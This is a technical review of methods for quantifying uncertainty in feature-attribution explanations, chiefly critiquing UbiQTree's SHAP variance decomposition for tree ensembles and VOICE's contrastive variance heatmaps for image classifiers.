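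| Pattern | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Simulation and approximation agree | Weight noise: all five explainers, both datasets. Input noise: occlusion on both datasets, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on Auto MPG |
| Both give zero variance for small noise | Input noise: plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation on Auto MPG |
| Simulated variance stops falling as the noise shrinks | Input noise: all four gradient-based explainers on MNIST |

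### How ReLU kinks produce zero variance and plateaus

Between its kinks, a ReLU network has a constant gradient, so noise that crosses no kink does not change a gradient explanation at all.

The function $f(x)=\max(0,x)$ shows how both patterns arise. Its gradient is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. At $x=0.05$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 practically never makes the input negative, so the variance of the gradient is practically zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of the draws are negative and the variance is $0.31\times0.69=0.21$. The first-order approximation gives zero in both cases because the gradient is constant near 0.05. At $x=0$, half of the draws are negative however small the noise is, so the variance stays at 1/4.

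A plateau that extends down to noise of $10^{-6}$ therefore requires inputs that lie almost exactly on kinks. Digit images may provide them, because most of their pixels are exactly black. A neuron whose inputs are all black pixels receives only its constant term, and if that term is zero, the neuron sits on its kink. This would also explain why the plateau appears for Integrated Gradients, which normally smooths out kinks by averaging along a path, because background pixels stay black all the way from a black baseline to the image. Chiaburu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they removed the ReLU. The plateau then turned into agreement for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients and into zero variance for the other two methods, as the theory predicts for a network without kinks.

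LIME and KernelSHAP also reach a plateau, but theirs occurs because their own sampling noise remains as the input noise disappears. The height of that plateau is the explainer variance.

The agreement for weight noise is only limited evidence for the approximation. Chiaburu and colleagues disturbed only the last layer, and the output of the fuel-economy network is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs. Its gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion scores are therefore exactly linear in the disturbed weights, so the approximation could not fail for them. It might fail for noise in earlier layers, which could switch neurons on or off.

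The paper on uncertainty attribution extended the approximation to dropout. Dropout switches off neuron $j$, which has activation $a_j$, with probability $p$. The activation therefore changes by either $-a_j$ or zero, and the variance of this change is $p(1-p)a_j^2$. Putting these variances into $\Sigma$ gives a forecast for the variance of each score. On the wine data, the similarity between forecast and simulation for Integrated Gradients was 0.92 (out of 1) when dropout affected all layers, and 0.99 for a variant that switched off individual weights in the final layer only.

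### Does the spread represent uncertainty about the model?

Sarpong and Commey consider two questions open: how an attribution should represent uncertainty from training, and what a distribution of scores would mean. The formulas above do not settle this, because the distribution's meaning comes from $q$ or $\Sigma$.

Noise whose size is chosen by hand measures only sensitivity. To represent epistemic uncertainty, $\Sigma$ has to be estimated from the data, which a Laplace approximation could do. The product $J_\omega\Sigma J_\omega^{\top}$ would then estimate the model part without sampling, as long as the explanation changes smoothly with the weights.

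The Laplace approximation also involves tuning. Chen and colleagues set the precision (the inverse of the variance) of each weight to $sF+\delta$, where $F$ is the estimated curvature of the loss and $\delta$ comes from the prior. They chose $s=1.75\times10^{10}$ so that the sampled networks' confidence matched the confidence observed on validation data. The companion study used $s=10^{11}$ and a prior 1,000 times as precise.

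Matching the predictions does not ensure that the explanations are calibrated. In the duplicated-income example, predictions are the same for every $w$ and so cannot determine how widely $w$ should vary. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi illustrate this with three networks drawn from their Laplace approximation. All three correctly identified a waveform as a combination of flicker and sag, with similar confidence, but their explanations differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had driven the decision.

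For dropout, the spread depends on the chosen probability $p$. A neuron with an activation of 2 and $p=0.2$ contributes a variance of $0.2\times0.8\times4=0.64$, whether the network learned from a hundred examples or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, but nothing in the formula makes this variance shrink, though the activations can change. Tuning $p$ on validation data, as the wine experiment did, weakens this objection but again calibrates only the predictions.

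A deep ensemble has no such setting, and its members are models that someone could have deployed. But they share their training data. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients has a single best solution, so fully trained copies with different seeds are identical and the model part is zero, even if 20 rows of data leave the coefficients very uncertain. Neural networks have many solutions, so their ensembles vary, but the spread omits the effect of drawing different training data. UbiQTree, a method for tree ensembles, adds the training data as a separate source of uncertainty.

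Input noise represents real uncertainty when its size comes from the measuring instrument, but that uncertainty is about the input, not the model. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, sampled plausible true values of each measurement and displayed the resulting range of LIME scores. They also tried penalising scores for poorly measured features. In a wine example, an error of ±1.0% in the alcohol reading reduced alcohol's score from 2.5 to 1.3 and shifted attribution to other features. Showing users the ranges improved their understanding of the system but not their decisions, whereas the penalised explanations did improve decisions. However, the penalty changes the quantity being estimated, so the smaller ranges do not mean that the original scores became more certain.

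Noisy inputs can also be used to test whether the spread across models grows when a classifier becomes unreliable. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi added noise to the recordings given to a classifier trained without noise. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell from 98% to 12%, but the average width of the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores rose by only about a third, from 0.117 to 0.155. One likely reason for the small increase is that networks drawn from a Laplace approximation all lie close to the same trained solution, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

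## UbiQTree: a three-part split of SHAP variance in tree ensembles

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so one trained forest already provides the collection of models that a deep ensemble has to build by repeated training. Each tree learns from its own bootstrap sample of the rows and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. Because Shapley values are additive, the forest's score for a feature is the average of its trees' scores. TreeSHAP computes each tree's score exactly, so the spread across trees contains no sampling noise from the explainer.

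*UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel et al., preprint 2025; *Patterns*, February 2026) uses this spread to measure uncertainty in SHAP scores for medical data. It proposes splitting the variance of a score into an aleatoric part, an epistemic part and an "entanglement" term for the dependence between the training data and the model. The formula for this split is wrong in general, but the algorithm does not use it, so the measured spread has to be judged separately.

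### Weighted samples of trees

A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the rows, and these out-of-bag rows can test the tree that never saw them. If tree $k$ of $K$ has out-of-bag accuracy $a_k$, UbiQTree gives it the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{\beta a_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{\beta a_j}}.$$

With the default $\beta=5$, a tree with an accuracy of 0.90 gets 1.65 times the weight of a tree with 0.80.

UbiQTree then draws random weights $\pi$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha w_1,\dots,\alpha w_K$, which divides a total of 1 among the trees. It picks trees with these probabilities to form a sub-ensemble and repeats the process $S$ times. Let $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ be the mean and variance of a feature's scores across the trees in sub-ensemble $s$. The algorithm calculates

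$$A=\text{average of }\sigma_s^2,\qquad E=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_s),\qquad C=\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_s,\sigma_s^2),$$

and calls them aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and entanglement. It also reports a 95% interval, the entropy of the scores and their sign stability, defined as the probability that the sign stays constant.

Before combining the sub-ensembles, the published algorithm adds half of a feature's variance across trees to its mean score as an "interaction adjustment". If two trees give scores of −0.2 and 0.2, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.04, so the adjusted score is 0.02. The adjustment can only raise a score, and the adjusted scores no longer sum to the prediction minus the base value.

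The parameter $\alpha$ controls how unequal each random division is. Tree $k$ receives weight $w_k$ on average for any $\alpha$, and the preference for accurate trees comes from $\beta$, although Dubey and colleagues describe a small $\alpha$ as favouring the most accurate trees and a large $\alpha$ as treating trees more evenly. With 100 roughly equal trees and $\alpha=0.5$, two picks for the same sub-ensemble land on the same tree about two-thirds of the time, so most sub-ensembles consist largely of copies of one or two trees.

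This setting also determines the split. Let $\bar\phi=\sum_k w_k\phi_k$ be the weighted average of the tree scores $\phi_k$, and let $V=\sum_k w_k(\phi_k-\bar\phi)^2$ be their weighted variance. The standard formulas for a Dirichlet distribution imply that, if each sub-ensemble contains many picks and the mean scores are left unadjusted, the expected values are

$$E=\frac{V}{1+\alpha},\qquad A=\frac{\alpha V}{1+\alpha}.$$

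Suppose a forest has two equally weighted trees with scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so that $V=0.01$. At $\alpha=0.25$, the epistemic part is 0.008 and the aleatoric part is 0.002. At $\alpha=4$, the epistemic part is 0.002 and the aleatoric part is 0.008, although the forest, the patient and the data are the same. The use cases set $\alpha$ to 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which would make the epistemic share 67%, 59% and 50% for every feature. The user's choice of $\alpha$ therefore changes how the forest's variance $V=A+E$ is divided, but not its total.

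### Belief and plausibility

UbiQTree also uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which describes incomplete evidence by assigning probability mass to sets of possible values instead of single values. The belief in a set $A$ is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside $A$, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap $A$:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}m(B).$$

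The gap between them is the mass of evidence that is compatible with $A$ but does not establish it. Dubey and colleagues propose that a human should check the explanation when the gap is large.

They divide the range of SHAP scores into intervals and let $m(A)$ be the share of trees whose score falls in any of the intervals in $A$. The masses must sum to 1, but these add up to more because each tree counts towards every set that contains its interval. With one interval for negative scores and one for positive scores, and 70% of trees giving positive scores, the masses are 0.3 for "negative", 0.7 for "positive" and 1 for "negative or positive", which add up to 2. The plausibility of a positive score is then 1.7. With ten intervals, the masses add up to 512.

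Assigning mass only to single intervals fixes the definition but makes it redundant. The belief and the plausibility of a positive score then both equal 0.7, which is just the share of trees with a positive score. The gap between them is always zero because the scores are exact and leave no ambiguity to represent.

A gap between belief and plausibility would appear if each tree gave a range of scores, such as those that *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* derives from a few extra training examples in a tree's leaves. Suppose six of ten trees have ranges entirely above zero, three have ranges that include zero, and one has a range entirely below it. The belief that the score is positive is then 0.6 and the plausibility is 0.9. The gap of 0.3 comes from the three trees whose leaves contain too few examples to determine the sign.

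### Three medical datasets

Dubey and colleagues applied UbiQTree to three classification tasks. The first was to classify hospital stays as short (under three days), medium or long (seven days or more), using MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 adult intensive-care patients. The forest had 100 trees and an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 94.7%. The second was to sort 200,100 ovarian cancer records into four risk levels. The third was to predict survival for 4,024 breast cancer patients from the US cancer registry SEER, and the model had 50 trees and an F1 score of 84.4%. They drew 30, 20 and 50 sub-ensembles for the three tasks, respectively.

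The table lists the three features with the largest average absolute scores in each class. The spread is the standard deviation that UbiQTree reports as epistemic uncertainty. The last column gives the correlation, across features, between the average absolute score and its standard deviation.

| Class | Leading features | Spread | Sign stability (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay | transfers, clinical notes, callouts | 0.133, 0.104, 0.065 | 79.8, 77.0, 74.5 | 0.84 |
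| Medium stay | transfers, callouts, clinical notes | 0.133, 0.148, 0.101 | 73.0, 46.5, 51.3 | 0.89 |
| Long stay | transfers, clinical notes, callouts | 0.139, 0.126, 0.125 | 66.0, 47.8, 51.7 | 0.69 |
| Ovarian, no risk | alcohol, socioeconomic status, previous treatment | 0.053, 0.039, 0.056 | 30.0, 55.0, 21.2 | 0.30 |
| Ovarian, low risk | socioeconomic status, age, symptom | 0.013, 0.026, 0.012 | 53.5, 45.5, 43.0 | 0.26 |
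| Ovarian, medium risk | socioeconomic status, alcohol, previous treatment | 0.016, 0.020, 0.022 | 53.8, 35.0, 32.0 | 0.17 |
| Ovarian, high risk | socioeconomic status, alcohol, menstrual history | 0.023, 0.027, 0.021 | 55.8, 30.5, 40.0 | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer, either outcome | age, lymph nodes examined, tumour size | 0.034, 0.032, 0.031 | 97.2, 96.0, 97.9 | 0.79 |

In a callout, staff flag a patient for possible discharge or transfer from intensive care. Transfers, notes and callouts all accumulate during a stay, so they partly result from its length.

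In the preprint, Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025) suggest retraining the model when the standard deviation is 0.1 or more and asking an expert to check the explanation when it is between 0.05 and 0.1. Smaller values appear to qualify for automated decisions, although the range is misprinted as 0.05 to 0.05. The journal version has several of these inequality signs backwards. By these rules, the intensive-care model needs retraining, while every leading feature for breast cancer and for high ovarian risk qualifies for automated decisions.

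Dubey and colleagues draw the opposite advice from the correlations. They conclude that the most important features are also the least reliable, that explanations of high-risk ovarian predictions need careful human oversight, and that explanations of the breast cancer model's most critical predictions are unreliable. A hospital that followed both sets of advice would have to automate decisions while distrusting the explanations for them.

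The correlation is weak evidence of unreliability. If every feature's score varied by 20% of its size, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though all the features would be equally reliable in relative terms. Features whose scores scatter around zero with the same shape of distribution would also give a correlation of 1, because their average absolute value grows in proportion to the spread. Dividing the standard deviation by the size of the mean score would distinguish these cases. Dubey and colleagues plot this ratio for the intensive-care data but base their conclusions on the correlation.

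The paper also notes that the breast cancer results are the same for patients who lived and patients who died, and concludes that the pattern is a fundamental property of the model. But the two predicted probabilities always sum to 1, so a feature's scores for the two outcomes are negatives of each other and must have the same spread.

The sign stability of 21.2% is harder to interpret, because the more common sign must account for at least half of a feature's scores if none of them is zero. Either many scores were zero or the measure does not count the more common sign. If it counts positive scores, 21.2% would mean that most scores were negative or zero, which is not obviously unstable.

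The ovarian classifier may also have been less accurate than a model that always predicted "no risk", which would be right about 60% of the time because about 60% of the records belong to that class. The classifier's F1 score was 55.7%, which equals its accuracy if Dubey and colleagues averaged the score in the same way as for the other two datasets. They then explained a separate forest with different settings, so the score does not describe the model whose explanations they studied.

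### What the spread across trees can show

A feature's average SHAP score across a forest doesn't show how much the score varies between trees. An average of 0.02 may mean that every tree has a small positive score, or that half the trees have a score of 0.30 and the other half −0.26. The spread of the scores distinguishes these cases and takes little extra computation, since TreeSHAP already computes a score for each tree. Someone investigating a surprising prediction might reasonably start with the features whose scores vary widely between trees.

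But the trees in a forest are meant to differ, and averaging smooths out their differences. The trees make their random choices independently, so with the training data fixed, the variance of the forest's score across seeds is the variance of one tree's score divided by $K$. If single trees have a standard deviation of 0.15, roughly the size of the largest values for intensive care, the score of a 100-tree forest has a standard deviation of only 0.015. A clinician who sees only the forest's explanation would notice little change after a rerun.

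For the same reason, a spread that crosses a threshold of 0.1 is a poor signal to retrain. A new forest with the same settings would have about the same spread across its trees. Adding more trees would make the forest's score more stable but leave the spread unchanged.

The spread also does not measure how much the forest's score would change with a new group of patients. Each bootstrap sample imitates a new dataset, but the spread across single trees also includes the effect of choosing features at random. New patients could shift all the trees' scores in the same direction, and averaging over trees would not remove that shift.

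### Testing the formula

The formula in the journal version treats both the training data $D$ and the model $f$ as random. For the score $\phi$ of one feature and one patient, it states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_D[\mathrm{Var}_f(\phi\mid D)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f(\mathbb E_D[\phi\mid f])}_{\text{epistemic}}-\mathcal C(f,D),$$

where the entanglement term is

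$$\mathcal C(f,D)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb E_D[\phi\mid f],\;\mathbb E_f[\phi\mid D]\big).$$

A simple counterexample refutes the formula. Suppose the training program ignores the data and tosses a fair coin to choose between two models, one that gives the feature a score of 0 and one that gives it 1. The variance of the score is 1/4. The aleatoric term is 1/4, because the coin is just as random when the data are fixed. The epistemic term is also 1/4, because the model determines the score. The covariance is zero, because the average score is 1/2 for every dataset. The formula therefore gives 1/2, twice the true variance.

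Dubey and colleagues discuss this situation, where model and data are independent, as a special case. They correctly find that the covariance vanishes, but they are wrong that the formula then reduces to the standard decomposition. The standard decomposition conditions on the same variable in both terms, while theirs conditions on the data in one and on the model in the other, so it counts the coin twice.

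In practice, the model depends on the data. An exact explainer such as TreeSHAP then gives one score for each fitted model, provided the input and the background are fixed. Let $V_{\text{seed}}$ be the average variance across training seeds on fixed data, and let $V_{\text{data}}$ be the variance across datasets of the seed-averaged score. The true total is $V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{data}}$. The terms of the formula are

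$$V_{\text{seed}}+\big(V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{data}}\big)-V_{\text{data}}=2V_{\text{seed}}.$$

The middle term is the total variance, because the score does not vary once the model is known. The covariance equals $V_{\text{data}}$, which removes the data's influence from the result. The formula is correct only when $V_{\text{seed}}$ and $V_{\text{data}}$ are equal.

If training involves no randomness, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is zero and the formula gives a total variance of zero, no matter how much the scores depend on the data. This happens with boosted trees trained without random sampling, such as those trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data.

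### The failing step in the proof

The proof has six steps, and the first four are correct. Write $g(f)=\mathbb E_D[\phi\mid f]$ for the average score given the model and $h(D)=\mathbb E_f[\phi\mid D]$ for the average score given the data. After four steps, the proof arrives at

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\mathbb E_D[\mathrm{Var}_f(\phi\mid D)]+\mathrm{Var}(g)+\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\mathbb E[h^2]-\mathbb E[g^2].$$

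Both $g$ and $h$ average to the overall mean, so $\Delta=\mathrm{Var}(h)-\mathrm{Var}(g)$. Substituting this cancels $\mathrm{Var}(g)$ and leaves the ordinary law of total variance.

The fifth step instead concludes that $\Delta=-\mathcal C(f,D)$. It relies on the claim that $\mathbb E[gh]=\mathbb E[h^2]$, which is true if the model determines the score but can fail if model and data are independent. Even when the claim is true, it only shows that the covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(h)$. The conclusion also requires $\mathrm{Var}(g)=2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)$, which is not justified in the proof. In the coin example, $\Delta=1/4-1/2=-1/4$, but the covariance is zero.

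Dubey and colleagues interpret the minus sign as a correction, and say that the standard framework overestimates the variance when the two averages are positively correlated. But the law of total variance needs no such correction, because it holds exactly whether or not the model depends on the data.

### Two meanings of entanglement

The covariance in the formula is between two average scores. Elsewhere, Dubey and colleagues describe entanglement as the covariance between a feature's mean score and its variability, which is what the algorithm calculates. In the use cases, they measure it as the correlation across features between importance and spread. These are different quantities, so the value of one does not determine the others.

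The discrepancy goes back to an earlier version of the preprint, in which Dubey and colleagues added the covariance between mean and variance to the formula twice. A variance is in squared units of the score, but this covariance is in cubed units, so the two cannot be added. Switching the scores from fractions to percentage points, for example, would multiply the variance by 10,000 and the covariance by a million. The later formula fixes the units, but the algorithm still calculates the old term.

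That term does not measure dependence between data and model either. Under the same assumptions as the split into $A$ and $E$, its expected value is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\alpha)(2+\alpha)}\sum_k w_k(\phi_k-\bar\phi)^3 .$$

The sum measures how lopsided the tree scores are. It is positive if a few trees score the feature far above the rest, negative if a few score it far below, and zero if the scores are symmetrical. It can be nonzero for a forest trained only once on a fixed dataset.

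### Is training randomness aleatoric?

Dubey and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty in the usual way, but they apply the label to the variance caused by randomness in training on fixed data. This is somewhat justified, because the seed is drawn at random and nobody can predict its effect before training, just as nobody can predict a coin toss.

The usual definition fits badly, though, because the variation in these scores does not come from randomness in the outcomes. Averaging over more trees or more forests removes it without any new observations. Many researchers would call the variation epistemic, since the seeds produce different models and the data do not show which one is right. Others would call it procedural, because it comes from a known program and anyone with enough computing time can average it out. The procedural label is more informative for a hospital deciding what to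 do, since it makes clear that the remedy is more computation rather than data from more patients.

UbiQTree correctly describes its epistemic term as the variance that arises because different datasets give different mean scores. That variance is $\mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb E_f[\phi\mid D])$, but the formula has $\mathrm{Var}_f(\mathbb E_D[\phi\mid f])$. Correcting the term and dropping the covariance would turn the decomposition into the law of total variance. The algorithm still could not estimate the corrected term, because it draws all its sub-ensembles from one forest trained on one dataset.

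The uncertainty labels are also debatable in a related study of medical images. *UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) combines Dirichlet sampling with Dempster-Shafer theory to produce belief, plausibility and fusion maps for SHAP explanations of pathology, ophthalmology and radiology images. It counts noise from varying image resolution as epistemic uncertainty. The part of that noise due to detail the scanner failed to record would normally be aleatoric, because more images of the same quality would not restore the detail.

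### Crossing data samples with seeds

A correct split conditions on the data in both terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\mathbb E_D[\mathrm{Var}(\phi\mid D)]+\mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb E[\phi\mid D]).$$

This is the same law that separates the model part from the explainer part, with the training data in place of the trained model. If the explainer is exact, the two terms are $V_{\text{seed}}$ and $V_{\text{data}}$.

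A researcher can split the variance into three parts by training a model for every combination of data sample and seed. Hwang and colleagues did not use this kind of crossed design, as they varied model seeds and explainer seeds in separate experiments. The score then splits, as theirs does, into an overall average, an effect of the data sample, an effect of the seed and an interaction. If the data samples and seeds are independent, the variances of the three effects add up to the total variance. Suppose two data samples and two seeds, all equally likely, give these scores.

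| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sample A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Data sample B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The averages for the two data samples lie 0.15 below and above the overall average, so the data part is $0.15^2=0.0225$. The seed averages lie 0.10 below and above the overall average, so the seed part is $0.10^2=0.0100$. If the two effects were additive, sample B with seed 2 would score $0.30+0.15+0.10=0.55$, but it scores 0.60. Each of the four scores differs from its additive prediction by 0.05, so the interaction part is $0.05^2=0.0025$. The three parts sum to 0.0350, the variance of the four scores.

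Conditioning on the data gives the same total. The variance across seeds is 0.0025 for sample A and 0.0225 for sample B. Their average, 0.0125, equals the seed part plus the interaction, and the remaining 0.0225 is the data part. UbiQTree's formula gives a total of 0.0225 if $f$ stands for the seed and 0.0250 if it stands for the fitted model, and both are too low.

These calculations treat the two data samples and two seeds as the only possibilities. In a real study they are a selection from many, and chance differences inflate the parts by different amounts. With $n_D$ data samples and $n_s$ seeds, the usual estimates are

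$$\hat\sigma_D^2=\frac{M_D-M_{Ds}}{n_s},\qquad \hat\sigma_s^2=\frac{M_s-M_{Ds}}{n_D},\qquad \hat\sigma_{Ds}^2=M_{Ds},$$

where $M_D$, $M_s$ and $M_{Ds}$ are the mean squares (sums of squared effects over all cells, divided by their degrees of freedom). In the example they are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and the estimates are 0.040 for the data, 0.015 for the seeds and 0.010 for the interaction. Two of each are far too few for a reliable result.

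Most studies have only one dataset, so they have to create the data samples by resampling its rows. If the explainer is also random, separating the interaction from explainer variance takes at least two runs per cell.

Crossing seeds with data samples is most useful when a seed means the same thing for every sample, as when it fixes a neural network's starting weights. In a random forest, the seed mainly picks row numbers, and the same number refers to different patients in different samples. The seed's own effect is therefore likely to be small, with most of the seed-related variance in the interaction between seed and data sample. For forests, a researcher can instead use new seeds for each data sample and apply the two-part law.

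## VOICE: splitting a prediction's variance by what a heatmap leaves out

Unlike UbiQTree, *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024), a method for image classifiers, starts from a correct form of the law of total variance, but it applies the law to the prediction rather than the attribution. It uses the law to justify a second heatmap that marks where an ordinary heatmap is uncertain. In the paper's main example, the network VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a dog and a cat as "bull mastiff". The ordinary heatmap highlights the dog's face, and the VOICE map highlights its snout and upper body. Prabhushankar and AlRegib interpret this as the network being uncertain about the snout because other breeds share it.

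### The split

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ the network's output. Multiplying the image by the heatmap, pixel by pixel, gives a masked image $S_x$ in which only the highlighted areas stay visible. The variance of the output then splits into

$$V(y)=V\big(E(y\mid S_x)\big)+E\big(V(y\mid S_x)\big).$$

$E(y\mid S_x)$ is the average output over all images that look the same after masking, and the first term is the variance of that average across masked images. $V(y\mid S_x)$ is the variance of the output among images that look the same after masking, and the second term is the average of that variance across masked images.

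Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute the remainder to the features that the heatmap did not select. This is correct for a deterministic trained network, because if the selected features stay the same, only the others can change the output. They then conclude that the remainder is the uncertainty of the explanation, which does not follow.

A two-pixel image shows how the split works. Suppose each pixel is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $y=0.6x_1+0.2x_2$.

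| Pixel the heatmap keeps | Variance of the mean | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| $x_2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Keeping the more influential pixel makes the first term larger and the remainder smaller, so a good heatmap increases the first term. No heatmap can change the total variance. Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue the opposite in the VOICE paper. They say that the common test of a heatmap, masking the image and checking whether the prediction stays the same, reduces the first term and so partly reduces the network's uncertainty. But these tests also compare average outputs, not variances. In tutorial slides, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) call one explainer better than another if its masked images give a higher expected output for the class.

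The split also needs a rule for how the input varies, because for one fixed image and one fixed network, $y$ is a single number and every variance is zero. Prabhushankar and AlRegib define predictive uncertainty as the variability of the output when the input changes, but they do not specify which changes to consider or how likely each one is. The mask must also remove information from the image. A heatmap with the value 0.5 everywhere only dims the image, so the masked image still determines the original and the remainder is zero, even though the heatmap highlights no particular region.

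### Output variance and attribution variance

The remainder can be positive even when the attribution does not vary. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is $(0.6, 0.2)$ for every image, but the remainder is 0.01 if the heatmap keeps $x_1$.

The attribution can also vary when the remainder is zero. In the duplicated-income example, a mask that keeps one copy of income still determines the prediction, so there is no remainder, but the attribution $(w,1-w)$ changes whenever retraining changes $w$. The remainder therefore measures how much of the output's variation the selected features fail to account for. This helps assess a heatmap's completeness, but it differs from the variance of the attribution itself, which Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro measured by sampling networks.

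### From contrastive explanations to a pixel map

One could estimate the remainder by randomly changing the hidden area many times and recording the output. Prabhushankar and AlRegib reject this as inefficient because most such changes leave a well-trained network's prediction unchanged. VOICE instead uses contrastive explanations, which show why the network predicted class $P$ rather than some other class $Q$. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduced them with the example of a spoonbill photograph. The ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's body, while the explanation of why the network predicted "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo" highlights its neck.

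Both heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer produces activation maps $A^k$, coarse grids that show where in the image the network has detected particular patterns. Grad-CAM computes

$$M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to $A^k$, averaged over the grid. It then enlarges $M$ to the size of the image. The contrastive version replaces the class score with the cross-entropy loss $J(P,Q)$, the loss that training would minimise if $Q$ were the right answer.

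VOICE has three steps:

1. The network predicts $P$, and the explainer draws the ordinary heatmap.
2. The explainer draws a contrastive heatmap for each of the $R$ classes whose predicted probability exceeds 0.00001.
3. VOICE calculates the variance of the $R$ heatmaps at each pixel and rescales the result.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib chose the threshold by eye, using the dog-and-cat photograph. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.00001 improved the map, and lowering it further made no visible difference.

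The table works through an invented image with four pixels and three contrast classes.

| | Jowls | Snout | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why bull mastiff? | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Why not boxer? | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Why not tiger cat? | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Why not golf ball? | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Variance of the three contrasts | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| VOICE map (variance divided by its maximum) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

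The snout has the highest variance because it matters more for ruling out a boxer than for ruling out a cat or a golf ball. The jowls have zero variance because they matter equally in all three comparisons, and so does the background because it doesn't matter in any of them.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib summarise the VOICE map with two numbers. Intersection over union (IoU) measures its overlap with the ordinary heatmap. It is the same ratio as in the power-disturbance experiments, computed from the pixels above a threshold in each map. Only the snout exceeds a threshold of 0.1 in both maps, and three pixels exceed it in at least one, so the IoU is 1/3. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean of the VOICE map divided by its standard deviation across pixels, here 0.76. It rises as the uncertainty spreads more evenly over the image. Prabhushankar and AlRegib treat a high value of either number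 as a reason to distrust the explanation.

### Correct and incorrect predictions

The experiments used 500 random photographs from ImageNet, six pretrained networks and four explainers: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad. The table gives the averages for Grad-CAM.

| Network | IoU: correct / wrong | SNR: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.53 / 0.62 | 1.04 / 1.30 |
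| SqueezeNet | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.40 / 1.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.39 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.95 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.59 / 0.79 | 1.15 / 1.46 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 1.01 |

Across all the explainers, SNR was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations and IoU was higher in 22, although the averages come without confidence intervals. The two exceptions were Grad-CAM++ and Guided Backpropagation on the Swin Transformer. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to the 7 × 7 grid behind Grad-CAM++, which creates spurious overlap when enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Raising the IoU threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 did turn a 14% decrease into a 73% increase. But Guided Backpropagation scores pixels directly, so the grid cannot explain its result.

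The study also does not compare VOICE with simpler ways of detecting errors. Prabhushankar and AlRegib made such a comparison in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (2024) for a related score, GradTrust, which uses the variance of gradients in a network's last layer. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, GradTrust ranked predictions by reliability better than the softmax probability did on all 14 networks, but the margin between the two highest outputs did better than GradTrust on five. VOICE would need to do well in a similar test to justify its extra computation for finding errors.

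### Noisy and corrupted images

VGG-16 classified one spoonbill photograph correctly at the seven lowest levels of added noise and incorrectly at eight much stronger levels. While the predictions were still correct, Grad-CAM's IoU gradually fell as the noise increased, although a measure of uncertainty should rise.

A larger test used CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels to 10,000 small images. Prabhushankar and AlRegib report three kinds in detail. For blur and reduced contrast, IoU and SNR changed similarly to the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. For JPEG compression, they diverged from it at the third and fourth levels when predictions were wrong. The paper calls the log-likelihood a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but a low value shows only that the network gave the true class a low probability, which blurred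 data can cause as easily as a poorly determined model can.

The next table gives the areas under the IoU and SNR curves over the five levels. Prabhushankar and AlRegib consider a lower area better.

| Explainer | Blur: IoU / SNR | Contrast: IoU / SNR | JPEG: IoU / SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
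| Guided Backpropagation | 0.46 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.27 / 0.47 |

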